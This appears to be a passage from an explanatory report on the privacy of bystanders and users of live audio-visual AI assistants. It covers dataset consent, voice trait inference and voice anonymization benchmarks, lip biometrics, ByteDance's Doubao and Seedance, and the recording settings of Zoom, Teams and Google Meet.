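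This automated process had no step for asking the speakers for consent. At most, they had agreed to give an interview and have it published. The software also had to analyze the interviewers' faces to exclude them from the dataset.

According to *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018), the clips also come with the speaker's name, the original video's ID and the clip's start and end times. The researchers used this data to build a demonstration that finds the celebrity whose voice is most like the user's. They noticed a few labelling errors, including one that confused Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, with the talk-show host Conan O'Brien. People are unlikely to ask for such errors to be corrected if they don't know they are in the dataset.

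Publishing a video is not consent to every later use of it, but the GDPR lifts its ban on processing biometric data that a person has "manifestly made public". A celebrity's televised face and voice might qualify. It is harder to argue that the celebrity made public a voice sample labeled with their name and used to train speaker recognition, or later to teach an assistant to read lips.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't necessarily end its use. Chen and colleagues left the LRS3 dataset out of their tests because it was no longer publicly available, but Godiva and colleagues trained AV-STE on it the following year.

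Everyone in Seamless Interaction, by contrast, agreed to take part. The dataset supplied nine-tenths of the material in the last stage of AV-Dialog's training. Between June 2024 and May 2025, Meta and its contractors recorded 4,284 adults in ten American cities. The participants were paid and signed a form consenting to the collection and use of their voice and image.

At the start of each session, a moderator told participants that the project aimed to "study how humans use visual cues in communication". The moderator didn't mention AI in this introduction, so participants would have had to learn about it from the consent form or the earlier briefing. The moderator also asked them not to share their own or anyone else's phone numbers, addresses or other personal details. Meta's instructions also covered health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. If someone shared such information,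 the moderator was supposed to have the passage cut.

Meta then checked the recordings again for sensitive material. Reviewers watched at least 30 seconds of every video, while AI models analyzed the transcripts and footage from all 14,000 hours of raw video. If any check flagged something, Meta removed the whole interaction, and it removed several hundred hours of data this way. The AI checks were good but not perfect, so some personal details may remain in the data.

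Under these standards, Ben's call to the clinic would never have reached the training set. He would have known about the camera, and a moderator would have stopped him when he mentioned his back. There is no moderator in Ana's kitchen to stop people from sharing such details.

Even this consent can't be fully withdrawn, because Meta released most of the dataset for other researchers to download and participants can't recall every copy. Someone who talked to a stranger in Boise in 2024 may since have helped train a lip-reading assistant in Seattle and test another in South Korea without hearing about either.

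### Does a video-call habit carry over to an AI?

Chen and colleagues address privacy in one sentence near the end of their paper, observing that capturing voices and lip movements is common on platforms like Zoom but "still demands strict attention to privacy". They also suggest watermarking the assistant's speech to prevent scams, but propose no specific protection for the people on camera.

They are right that the capture is familiar. Ana knows her laptop sends pictures of her lips whenever she makes a video call, and this has some weight in the balancing test for legitimate interests. Anyone on a video call expects software to process their picture to transmit it. They have less reason to expect the company to keep the picture, and still less to expect it to train a model on the picture.

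Consent has to be specific. On an ordinary video call, Ana agrees to let her sister see her. AV-Dialog turns the same picture into words and uses it to time its replies. Her phone's request for camera access could look identical in both cases, so tapping "Allow" wouldn't show that she understood the difference.

People on video calls mute themselves to say something private to someone in the room, relying on the fact that few colleagues can read lips. If an assistant kept computing lip features while the microphone was muted, it could recover some of those words. Ana has learned from video calls that muting keeps her words private, so she would wrongly expect the same from the assistant.

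Ben's experience would mislead him too. If Ana were calling her mother, he would probably hear her mother's voice, and her mother might mention that she could hear everything he was saying to the clinic. But AV-Dialog is trained to ignore other speakers, and the better it does that, the less likely Ben is to find out that it is processing his voice.

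## Experiments on what voice and face reveal, and on hiding it

When Ben calls the clinic, his voice gives the provider that receives the call clues to his age, sex and origin. It may also be distinctive enough to link this recording to others of him. Researchers have measured how well software can detect such clues and how well other software can hide them.

### Guessing personal traits from a voice

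Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, played 22,064 audio clips, most of them from public lectures, to 13 AI models. They told each model to ignore what the person said and judge one trait from the sound alone. They took the correct answers mainly from official biographies and public records, and counted a refusal as a wrong answer.

| Trait | Guessing (estimate) | Best of the 13 models | Average of the nine open-source models |
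|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Accent | 14% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
| Age | 25% | 50.3% | 30.5% |
| Education | 25% | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| Income | 33% | 61.2% | 25.9% |
| Social class | 33% | 47.2% | 26.6% |
| Weight | 25% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Health | 50% | 49.6% | 42.9% |

The guessing rates assume that the categories in the paper's examples are the full set and equally common. They are only a rough guide, because the models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

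Wang and colleagues conclude that these models extract private traits from voices, but for most traits only the best models do. On average, the open-source models clearly beat guessing only on gender and accent. Taking the best of 13 models also makes the results look stronger, because a model that happens to favor the most common answer will appear to detect the trait.

To check for such habits, the researchers asked the same questions with empty audio. MERaLION, which had the second-best score on income, gave much the same spread of answers whether or not the audio contained a voice. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which scored highest on income and education, changed its answers, so it was using something in the clips, though not necessarily the voice. In one of the paper's examples, a model based its guess that a speaker had a doctorate partly on the "formal, academic setting".

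The health result is no better than chance. Those clips contained coughs, sighs and laughter, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could tell from ordinary speech that Ben has a bad back.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step improved its guesses about accent, education and income, but the same instruction made some other models' guesses worse.

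Emotion is easier to test, because actors can perform it on request. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify clips from ten actors as neutral, sad, angry or happy. On average across the four emotions, the software classified 71% of clips correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. People often express emotion less clearly in ordinary life than actors do in a performance, so an employer who relied on such software would make many mistakes, even where the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work did not apply.

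Some models refuse to guess certain traits. GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about weight and 94% of those about income. When Wang and colleagues told six other models to avoid speculating about sensitive traits, their average refusal rate rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. A model's refusals also protect people only from those who use that model. A company that holds the recordings can train its own software to classify them.

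Anyone who wanted to profile Ben would also use his words. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) describes an agent that combines a model for listening with a language model for reasoning, and reports that the agent inferred more than the comparison systems. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists the disclosure of background speakers and surrounding conversations as a separate kind of privacy leak. Disclosing Ben's appointment would be a leak of this kind, however ordinary his voice sounded.

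### The equal error rate

To identify a speaker, software turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar across recordings of the same person. It then scores how similar two embeddings are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose someone tests the software on 100 pairs of recordings of the same person and 1,000 pairs of recordings of different people:

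| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 of 100 (4%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| 0.6 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| 0.7 | 22 of 100 (22%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

At a threshold of 0.6, both kinds of error occur at the same rate, 10%, which is called the equal error rate (EER). Software with an EER near 0% can reliably link a voice to its owner. At 50%, it does no better than random guessing, so *DP-VOXLET* (2026), a paper on hiding speakers' identities, treats 50% as perfect privacy.

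How a given EER affects Ben's privacy depends on how many people the software has to choose from. At the 0.6 threshold, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce about 1,000 false matches. But an EER of 10% could work quite well for a company that only wanted to know whether the man in Ana's kitchen was the same man as last week.

### Disguising a voice

The VoicePrivacy challenges, which began in 2020, are competitions to build software that hides who is speaking while keeping the speech usable for other purposes. In 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. Tomashenko and colleagues describe the task as a game between a user, who disguises recordings before sharing them, and an attacker, who tries to identify the speakers.

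Most systems split speech into what the person says, the rise and fall of the pitch, and the features that distinguish the speaker. They replace the speaker's features with those of another voice, real or artificial, and generate new speech from the result. One of the organizers' systems also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each speech sound by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, because people have recognizable habits of intonation.

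The strongest disguise keeps only the words. A team at Johns Hopkins University transcribed each recording and had a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud. A more moderate system from Nanjing blended small pieces of several other people's voices and tried to keep the speaker's emotion. The Johns Hopkins team also entered a system that used the transcript method for some recordings and converted the others to another person's voice.

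| Version of the speech | EER | Word error rate | Emotions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Blended voices (Nanjing) | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Mixture (Johns Hopkins) | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcribed and read aloud (Johns Hopkins) | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

Disguising a voice makes speech only slightly less intelligible but obscures emotion far more. Even when a synthetic voice read the words, speech recognition made fewer than four errors per hundred words, but the emotion classifier recognized almost none of the sad clips.

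This trade-off would work well for Ana's question about the tap, since the assistant doesn't need to know how she feels, but poorly for a call to her sister, who wants to hear Ana's own voice. Tomashenko and colleagues mention newer methods that change the features machines rely on while keeping the voice recognizable to human listeners. Those methods might suit calls between people, although a human reviewer could still recognize Ana.

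Some disguises also use the voices of people who never volunteered them. The Johns Hopkins team picked target speakers for its voice conversion at random from VoxCeleb's celebrity interviews.

Disguising a voice does not change the words spoken. If Ben gives the clinic his name and date of birth, the recording still identifies him, even if the disguise is perfect.

### How a trained attacker undoes the disguise

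An attacker who knows which software the user ran can use it to train a network to recognize disguised voices. In the 2024 challenge, the attacker disguised about 360 hours of speech from 921 identified people, then trained a network to tell them apart by whatever traces of the speaker remained. To check whether an unidentified recording came from a particular person, the attacker disguised known samples of that person's voice, averaged their embeddings and compared the result with the recording.

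Disguising speech protects speakers much less when the attacker has trained on disguised speech. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that many systems had EERs above 50% against an attacker who didn't know about the disguise. The best systems had EERs of 33–43% against an attacker who disguised the known samples but used a network trained on ordinary speech, and 16–26% against one who also trained the network on disguised speech.

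By 2024, six of the 36 systems had an equal error rate (EER) above 40% against a trained attacker, though two of them had broken the competition's rules. The organizers suspected that the attacker was too weak, so they held another competition to build stronger ones. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams attacked seven of the anonymization systems. The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or by 25% to 44% of its earlier value. The most successful approach against six of the seven systems was to take a network that already recognized speakers well and adapt it to disguised speech.

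The best disguises still had EERs above 25%, which the organizers call moderate protection. In their later account of the 2024 challenge, they say in one place that four leading systems fell below 20%. That doesn't fit the reported reductions, since a 44% cut from 40% leaves about 22%. By either figure, a system that had looked close to perfect revealed a good deal about who was speaking.

Some of the leaked identity information comes from how long people hold particular sounds and from their speech rhythm, which replacing the voice doesn't necessarily change. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) found remaining speaker traits in every kind of system it tested. Extra training to remove them raised the equal error rate (EER), with little effect on intelligibility.

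DP-VOXLET instead gives a mathematical guarantee for its disguise. Its highest EER was 41.2%, about as good as the leading 2024 entries. That test used the 2024 challenge's attacker, so a stronger attacker might lower the figure.

In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026), Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues made the attacker stronger for the newest round. The attacker trains first on a very large collection of converted voices, then on speech disguised by the system under attack. Another part of the competition requires one system to work in French, Spanish, English and German. *Listen to the Features* (2026) uses the new test. *LiveAnon* (2026), which disguises speech as it arrives, reports results under both the old and new rules and warns that they are not directly comparable, because an EER depends on both the attacker and the disguise.

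Ana would need a live system, but her kitchen is a harder setting than the tests. The main test recordings are audiobooks, in which one person reads clearly with no background sound. Tomashenko and colleagues say that these methods do not yet transfer directly to overlapping speakers. If Ben talks over Ana, software built for one voice might garble his words or leave part of his own voice audible.

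### Five clips are easier to link than one

An EER is an average, so it can look reassuring even when some people remain easy to identify. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the risk for each of 4,949 people. They disguised the speech with two of the VoicePrivacy organizers' systems and attacked it with three networks. An attack succeeded if the network ranked the right person first in a pool of known voices, which ranged from 21 to 22,024 people.

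When the attacker had one clip of a person, most people were almost never linked to their known voice. With five clips, most were linked in all 55 attempts. The clips average about five seconds, so five contain roughly 25 seconds of speech. Ana's fifteen-minute session would contain far more, and the provider would already know that the clips belonged together because they came from the same account.

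Dufour and colleagues also looked for people whose voices are always easy or always hard to link. Across 18 combinations of disguise, attacker and number of clips, only five people were consistently among the easiest and 166 among the hardest. But 87% of people were among the easiest at least once. A company that tests Ben's voice against one attacker therefore can't promise him that his voice is safe from others.

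The systems in this study were not the best available, and breaking a stronger disguise would probably take more speech. A provider that disguises recordings before storing them should still test the disguise on whole conversations, because those are what it stores.

### Recognizing people by their lips

Lips can identify someone by their appearance and by the way they move. *WhisperNetV2* (2024) uses both in a system for logging in without sound, and argues that together they are distinctive enough to be secure.

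In *Visual Words for Automatic Lip-Reading* (2014), software identified speakers from video of their lips 92% of the time when they said "bomb" and 94% of the time when they said "two". As with voices, a little more material helped a lot. When the software had to accept or reject a claimed identity, its average error rate fell from 28% with one word to 8% with two words.

These speakers said set words for the camera, which makes them easier to recognize than people in ordinary conversation. Later work has tried to relax such conditions. *Three-Dimensional Lip Motion Network for Text-Independent Speaker Recognition* (2020) describes a method meant to recognize people whatever they say, and *One-shot lip-based biometric authentication* (2023) describes one meant to recognize them from a single example.

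Lip video can also help a system recognize a speaker despite noise. *Visual Passwords Using Automatic Lip Reading* (2014) describes an early system that checked speakers' identities with an error rate of about 5% in clean sound and 40% in noise. Adding lip movements cut the error rate in noise to 10% but made little difference in clean sound. A running tap makes Ana somewhat harder to recognize by voice, but a system that also sees her lips can still identify her.

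Blurring helps protect people the assistant doesn't need to see. If Ana's phone blurred Ben's whole face before sending the video, the server would not receive his lip movements or most of what face recognition depends on, and Ana would get the same answer about her tap. The phone would first have to detect his face, and the blur would not affect his voice. Blurring is less useful for Ana herself, because a lip-reading assistant needs to see her mouth, so the phone could blur only the rest of her face.

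Extracting lip features on the phone would keep the picture off the server. But the server would still receive a detailed description of how Ana's mouth moves, which lip-based identification partly relies on. Researchers could measure how well these features identify people by training an attacker model on them and publishing its equal error rate (EER), as the VoicePrivacy organizers do for speech.

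### Pan Tianhong's photo and voice

In February 2026, a test of a video generator raised the possibility that a face alone could reveal a person's voice. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had just begun trials of Seedance 2.0, which generates video and sound together. Pan Tianhong, founder of the tech media outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face. According to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026), the model produced speech nearly identical to his real voice, although he had given it no recording.

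Software can estimate a person's sex and age from a photo, and from those a likely vocal pitch. But many men of Pan's age would fit the same estimate, and a photo doesn't show a person's accent or habits of speech. To reproduce Pan's own voice rather than a plausible one, the model would have needed much more information than his face provides.

Pan thought the model had got this information from his videos. ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026) reports that the model also generated footage resembling his company's office building, which he took as confirmation that ByteDance had trained it extensively on MediaStorm's work. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* adds that the model generated a view of him from behind.

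The building is the best evidence that the model recalled training data rather than inferring Pan's voice from his face. A model might infer a man's voice or the back of his head from his face, but not where he works. If it was trained on MediaStorm's videos, Pan, his office and his voice would have appeared together many times in them, and the photo could have prompted it to reproduce all of them.

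One demonstration can't settle the matter, especially when the person in the photo is judging the likeness. A better test would use photos of people with no public recordings, and listeners who know them would try to pick the generated voice from several similar ones. If the model was reproducing a voice learned from Pan's videos, it should give Ben a generic voice.

That would be good news for Ben, as long as nobody trains a model on recordings of him. Video from a live assistant pairs a person's face with their voice, as Pan's videos do. A model is much less likely to memorize someone from a few sessions than from years of broadcasts, but a company that trains on such video creates that risk for everyone in it.

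The HearSay results have the same problem. Many of the clips came from published lectures, so a model might have reproduced facts about some speakers from its training data instead of inferring them from their voices.

ByteDance responded within days by blocking users from uploading realistic photos or videos of people as references. Its Jimeng and Doubao apps also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. These changes make impersonation harder, but people who want an avatar now have to give ByteDance new recordings of their face and voice.

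### A leaked voice cannot be replaced

If someone steals Ben's password for the clinic's website, he can change it, but he can't change his voice or face. He also can't use a different voice for each service, as he can with passwords, so a recording that leaks from one company may help someone impersonate him to another. And he can't keep his voice secret, because he has to use it in front of other people.

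Software can also use a stolen voice recording to generate speech the person never said. TechNode mentions scams, fake news and attacks on people's reputations as possible abuses. A thief who has a recording of Ben asking about an appointment could try to generate one of him asking Ana's mother for money.

Copying a voice takes little audio. LiveAnon disguises users by making them all sound like one speaker from a public dataset, whose voice it copies from a three-second clip. Its tests measure how well it hides the user, not whether the copy would fool the speaker's family, which may take a longer or cleaner sample. But at least half of the HomePod's accidental recordings were longer than three seconds. Commercial tools also accept recordings directly. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says Seedance 2.5, released in July, can take up to ten audio clips as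 references for a single video.

An attacker might be able to clone Ben's voice from stored acoustic tokens, without an audio file. AV-Dialog uses these tokens, and so does one of the VoicePrivacy organizers' systems for disguising voices. That system takes a short run of tokens from another speaker and produces new speech in that speaker's voice.

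## Doubao's video calls: people in view who are not users

AV-Dialog is a research system, but Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant app, now does much the same job on phones across China. Doubao had 340 million monthly users in early 2026, according to DoNews, which cited the research firm QuestMobile. In April ByteDance added a full-duplex model, Seeduplex, to Doubao's voice calls. On August 5 it released SeedRealtime, which also takes in video, and a day later it made the new model available to everyone who makes video calls in Doubao, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包视频通话功能升级 接入原生音视频全双工大模型SeedRealtime* (2026), a Chinese news report.

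### One model that watches, listens and speaks

Most earlier video assistants used a chain of separate programs to recognize speech, interpret images and generate a voice. According to *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026), the launch announcement from the company's research team, ByteDance Seed, such chains cause delays and lose information between steps. SeedRealtime uses a single model that continuously takes in sound, video and text, and determines whom to listen to, what to look at and whether to speak.

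The model can therefore speak first. In one demonstration, a visitor to the Hebei Museum asks for a reminder when a certain bronze comes into view, and the model speaks up as the camera pans across it. In another, it interrupts someone who is pouring whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder. Neither would work if the camera came on only when the user asked a question. That helps ByteDance justify continuous capture for users who want this kind of help, but other museum visitors who come into view have not asked for it.

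ByteDance says human evaluators found half as many timing problems, such as replies to background chatter, as with chained systems. The announcement gives no underlying figures.

### The dinner, the airport and the father on the phone

ByteDance's demonstrations indicate what the company wants the model to do, but they are poor evidence of how often it makes mistakes, because the company chose them. Several involve people other than the user.

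Four friends are at dinner, all talking at once. The user introduces the others, and the model matches names to faces using details such as Qiqi's light hair and Julia's glasses. It greets Lele unprompted. From then on, it attributes each voice to the right person. When the friends discuss a trip, one wants the beach and an aquarium, another dreads the heat, and a third is allergic to seafood. The model suggests a plan to suit them all.

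Qiqi, Julia and Lele are invited participants, since they hear the introductions and know that something is listening. But the model has connected their names, faces and voices, and has added one friend's allergy, which would be health data under the GDPR. SeedRealtime attaches voices to named people, which is much closer to the unique identification in the GDPR's definition of biometric data than diarization software, which can separate voices while labeling them only "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". ByteDance could reply that the model relies partly on hair and glasses, and that it only has to distinguish four people for one evening.

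In the airport demonstration, the model correctly stays silent when the user's companion mentions "Old Li's flight" in passing. When the user later asks about the flight, the details have scrolled off the airport's display, but the model answers from what it saw earlier. ByteDance adds that "key information from casual chatter can also be properly retained". The demonstration doesn't fully support this, because the flight details came from the display. If the claim is true, the model may retain remarks it doesn't respond to, including this one about Old Li, who wasn't there to object.

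Some people in the demonstrations are bystanders. In a Sichuan restaurant, a server puts down a dish and says it goes well with rice, and the model translates this for a foreign diner. In a family home, a mother asks the model to teach her daughter the English names of animals while the father talks on the phone in the background. ByteDance treats his call as interference, and the model is right to ignore it. But it has to analyze the call to do so, which puts the father in the same position as Ben.

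### Working memory and storage

The model could answer the question about Old Li's flight because it still had access to information from earlier in the call. Keeping information about an allergy in this working memory during dinner is part of live processing, and the provider can erase the information when the call ends. Retention begins if the provider keeps it after the call.

If Ana had made the call at the dinner, she could test whether the service had kept anything by calling again a week later and asking which of her friends can't eat seafood. A correct answer would suggest that it had, but a wrong answer wouldn't show that it hadn't, because the company might have stored the recording without making it available to the model. ByteDance's announcement doesn't cover storage or training, and "retained" in it probably refers to working memory.

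Doubao now has long-term memory too. 爱范儿's *豆包加入个人助理之战，未来每个 AI 都想更「懂你」* (2026) reports that in November ByteDance introduced Xiaodou, a personal agent that combines such memory with the ability to act for the user. The article argues that a good agent has to piece together who someone is from hundreds of casual conversations, and that people reveal more in these than through clicks, especially when they speak. If such a memory also drew on video calls, it would contain facts about Ana's friends as well as Ana.

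爱范儿 also describes a proposal for people to keep their memories in a personal "pod", which an assistant could consult with permission, for example to check whether the user avoids nuts. A pod would let Ana decide who could read about her friend's allergy, but it would give the friend no more control.

### What the terms allow

By default, Doubao uses what people put into it to improve its models. *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？* (欧阳, 2026) reports on tests of Chinese assistants by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily in late May, before SeedRealtime's release. Doubao users could turn off this use of their data under "Privacy and permissions". According to an FAQ, ByteDance would link the data only to a random ID, would not give it to third parties and would not use it for other purposes without the user's consent. Tencent's Yuanbao left training off until the user turned it on, while Baidu's Wenxin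 and the assistant Kimi had no off switch.

Doubao's published commitment on data retention has been vague. Hu (2024), in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age*, examines the March 2024 privacy policy, which explicitly added conversation content to the data Doubao collects. ByteDance promised to keep personal information only "for the period necessary to provide Doubao services". That sets no deadline for deleting a recording, and for a service with long-term memory, the necessary period could last as long as the account.

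A random ID also does little to protect the friends at dinner. It hides whose account the recording came from, but if the user says "this is Julia" on camera, the recording still contains Julia's name, face and voice. To protect her, the company would have to remove all three from the recording. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed the policies of six American developers, and even for text, only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers before training.

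Google and OpenAI have clearer terms for live calls, with fixed retention periods and no training on recordings unless the user opts in. But according to Mistral AI's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*, the French company may train on voice messages from its consumer plans unless the user opts out.

Under all these terms, the account holder makes the choice for everyone in the recording. More people could soon be affected. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported in July that over 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, and that OpenAI was working on adding live video to its full-duplex mode.

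### Faces and voices in Chinese law

China's Civil Code protects a person's portrait even if no one takes measurements from it. The Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* explains that people have rights over the making, use and publication of their likeness, and that using information technology to misuse it can infringe those rights. If Julia objected to the footage of her at dinner, she would not have to prove that the model had computed anything from her face.

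Chinese data-protection law treats biometric information as sensitive. Measures on facial recognition that took effect on June 1, 2025 define facial information as biometric information associated with an identified or identifiable person. Julia is clearly identifiable once the user has introduced her, but matching her name to a pair of glasses for one evening may not be the kind of facial recognition the measures regulate.

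Some Chinese companies ask users for separate permission before analyzing their voices. DingTalk, a workplace app, has users accept separate terms for its voiceprint function, the *Personal Information Processing Rules for the Voiceprint Recognition Service* (2025). Southern Metropolis Daily found no equivalent in the leading AI assistants it examined. It also found their explanations of how they handle biometric information in pictures and speech incomplete.

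China's interim rules on generative AI require consent for training on personal information. Liu Jinrui, a legal scholar whom 欧阳 cites, doubts that training by default with an opt-out is justified, at least when users enter personal information. It is even harder to justify for bystanders. The father has no settings, so a company can't treat his failure to change one as agreement.

ByteDance has endorsed a stricter standard for a film project. In October a rumor spread that it was feeding the faces and voices of 150,000 film extras to its models. According to *15万名群演肖像声音喂给大模型？* (吕, 2026), Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, denied this and said the project needed each person's own authorization to use their likeness or voice. If ByteDance applied that standard to video calls, it would need authorization from the server and the father. This would be much harder to get than authorization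 from extras, who already have contracts with the film studio.

### Why a bystander can't simply agree

The case against these assistants on grounds of consent has three premises:

1. To work among several people, an assistant has to tell them apart.
2. To tell them apart, it has to process their voices and faces.
3. Bystanders have no account or screen through which to agree to this.

If the processing requires their consent, then nobody can properly use the assistant around other people.

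At the dinner, the assistant needs to tell people apart because it can't plan the trip well if it confuses the person who hates heat with the one who wants the beach. It has much less need to do so when someone is alone with an espresso machine. A developer could leave voice matching off until several people are talking to the assistant, although the software would still have to process audio to detect when that happens.

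It is harder to dispute that telling people apart involves processing data about them, however briefly. But a developer could have the system do this by voice alone or by position in the picture, which would reduce what it analyzes about each person.

Lele doesn't need an account to agree, because she can say yes across the table. The father could do the same if someone interrupted his call to ask. The argument is strongest for strangers in the background and for people like Old Li, whom others discuss in their absence.

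The conclusion also depends on whether the processing needs consent. As with Ben, a company could probably defend a moment's analysis of a bystander's voice under the GDPR without consent, but not biometric identification. The argument therefore counts heavily against a call in which the model learns the father's name, recognizes his voice and stores both for later calls, but it doesn't rule out one in which he is only heard in the background.

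### What users do about other people's privacy

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports interviews with people who have AI partners. Some took more care over other people's privacy than over their own. When conversations involved friends, family or colleagues, one participant masked their faces in photos and another used pseudonyms. These precautions require time to edit before sending, but on a live call the app starts sending Julia's face to the server as soon as the user turns the camera towards her.

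*不说姓名就安全？* (张, 2026), from Southern Metropolis Daily, describes a survey of more than 200 older people in China and interviews with over 20. Several had given AI apps photos of relatives, including grandchildren, to edit or animate, without considering what might happen to the faces. A 62-year-old woman who never told AI her name, phone number or address was surprised to learn that her voice counted as personal information too.

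Both studies asked users, so they are only indirect evidence of what bystanders want. Some participants objected strongly to capture they hadn't chosen. One participant with an AI partner uninstalled an app after reading that it could switch on her camera without permission. A 68-year-old in the Chinese study stopped using most apps that requested her face or voice after scammers used AI copies of both to defraud a relative. People like them would probably care about appearing in somebody else's call. But they may be more worried than most, and someone who objects to a hidden camera may not mind being in view of a friend's phone at dinner. To find out, researchers would have to interview people in the background of real calls and ask them separately about live processing, storage and training.

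### Asking, signaling, deleting and ignoring

The simplest remedy is for the user to ask the others for consent, which at the dinner would take one sentence during the introductions. Asking works less well when the user doesn't know what the others would be agreeing to. Two users in 张's report could not have told a friend how long the company would keep the friend's voice. One, aged 76, had an AI app that her daughter had installed, granting every permission for her. The other, aged 58, accepted each request because otherwise the app wouldn't work.

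A visible or audible signal would alert people whom the user forgets to ask. A phone could play a tone when a live session starts and display a bright border while it continues. The father could then take his call into another room, but the server would have little choice even with notice, because waiting on that table is part of the job. Devices without a screen would have to rely on lights and sounds even to inform their owners. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans a portable speaker of this kind for early 2027.

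Providers could also process calls without storing them. DuckDuckGo offers a voice chat that runs on OpenAI's models, and says that neither company keeps recordings after the session or uses the audio for training. Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* describes a more limited practice: the company deletes the audio after transcribing it but keeps the text. Deletion would protect bystanders more than a notice would, because it prevents later leaks and training without requiring them to do anything. But it does not protect them during the call. If Ana asked what Ben had just told the clinic, an assistant that retained background speech could tell her.

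The last possibility is to ignore anyone who hasn't enrolled. ByteDance already does this with faces on Douyin, its Chinese video app, where restaurants and other businesses livestream from premises full of customers. According to 南方都市报's *直播被动入镜面部自动模糊处理，抖音上线消费者肖像保护功能* (2026), a merchant turns on "face protection" and, before or during the stream, uploads the faces of staff or guests taking part, and the software blurs everyone else. By late August, more than 10,000 creators had used it in over 100,000 livestream rooms, according to 中金在线's *消费者被动入镜面部自动模糊，抖音生活服务人脸保护功能覆盖超10万个直播间* (2026).

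Douyin's default suits people who never agreed to anything, because customers can benefit from the feature without knowing about it. But the merchant has to turn it on, which Douyin only recommends. The blur also protects customers only from the audience. In a Doubao call, the company itself receives the picture, so the phone would have to do the blurring, as it would for Ben.

Ignoring other people by default would conflict with the dinner demonstration unless they had an easy way to join in. An assistant could treat an introduction as temporary enrollment. Once Lele had heard what the assistant does and agreed, it would follow her voice until the call ended, then delete the link between her voice and her name. The friends would lose almost nothing. The father would stay out of the lesson, as long as the phone could filter out his voice. The foreign diner would lose a useful translation,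 that of the server's remark about the rice, until the server agreed to it.

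## Zoom, Teams and Google Meet: how conferencing platforms handle recording

On Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, most people join from their own device, so the platform can tell each of them about a recording and ask for their consent, which Doubao had no way to do with the restaurant server. Whether the platform asks depends mostly on settings that the host or the host's employer controls.

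Suppose Ana hosts Monday's video meeting with the supplier, joined by a colleague, and uses the platform's own tools instead of a separate notetaker.

### Who starts the recording or the notes

A recording usually starts when someone on the host's side clicks a button. This is normally the host on Zoom, and the organizer or a presenter on Teams. On Meet, according to Google's *Record a video meeting*, the host's colleagues can also start a recording unless the host has turned on host controls. Participants from outside the host's organization can't, unless the host makes them co-hosts.

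AI note-taking increasingly starts automatically. Zoom users can set a summary to begin in every meeting they host. According to a guide from the University of Southern California, the summary begins as soon as anyone starts the meeting, even if the host is absent.

In July, Google (2026) announced that "Take notes for me" would start automatically by default in meetings of three or more people for customers on its Business Standard and Business Plus plans. The change began to take effect on September 29, according to Releasebot's *Google Meet Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements. Ana's meeting has three people, enough to meet the threshold. Either Ana or her employer can turn the setting off, and on Enterprise plans it is off unless an administrator turns it on.

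Google says the default is meant to help people remember to take notes. But the Business plans are for smaller companies, which are less likely to have someone checking such defaults, so many of their meetings will now produce AI notes without anyone having chosen to take them.

### What the others see, and whether they have to agree

Someone joining a Google Meet call first sees a waiting screen. Since early 2026, that screen has shown a more prominent notice if AI notes are on, according to Google's *New user controls for Take notes for me* (2026). During the call, Meet tells everyone that Gemini is taking notes and shows a pencil icon on their screens. It also notifies participants when a recording starts or stops.

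None of this requires the supplier to agree. In May, Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, that lets employers require participants to click to consent before capture begins. Google paused the rollout on June 17 to improve the feature, so some customers may not have it yet, although the help pages explain how to use it. Google's *Manage participant consent for Meet features* lists separate settings for recordings, transcripts and AI notes, so Ana's employer could ask the supplier to agree to a recording but not to AI notes of the same conversation.

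Zoom relies on a recording disclaimer. At Emerson College in Boston, all participants see it and hear an announcement when a recording starts, and hosts can't change this, according to the college's *Zoom Recording Security*. Rules are less strict at the University of Minnesota, where a guide shows hosts how to turn the announcement off. In 2021, Zoom's *Providing consent to be recorded* explained that administrators could show the consent request only to people from outside the organization.

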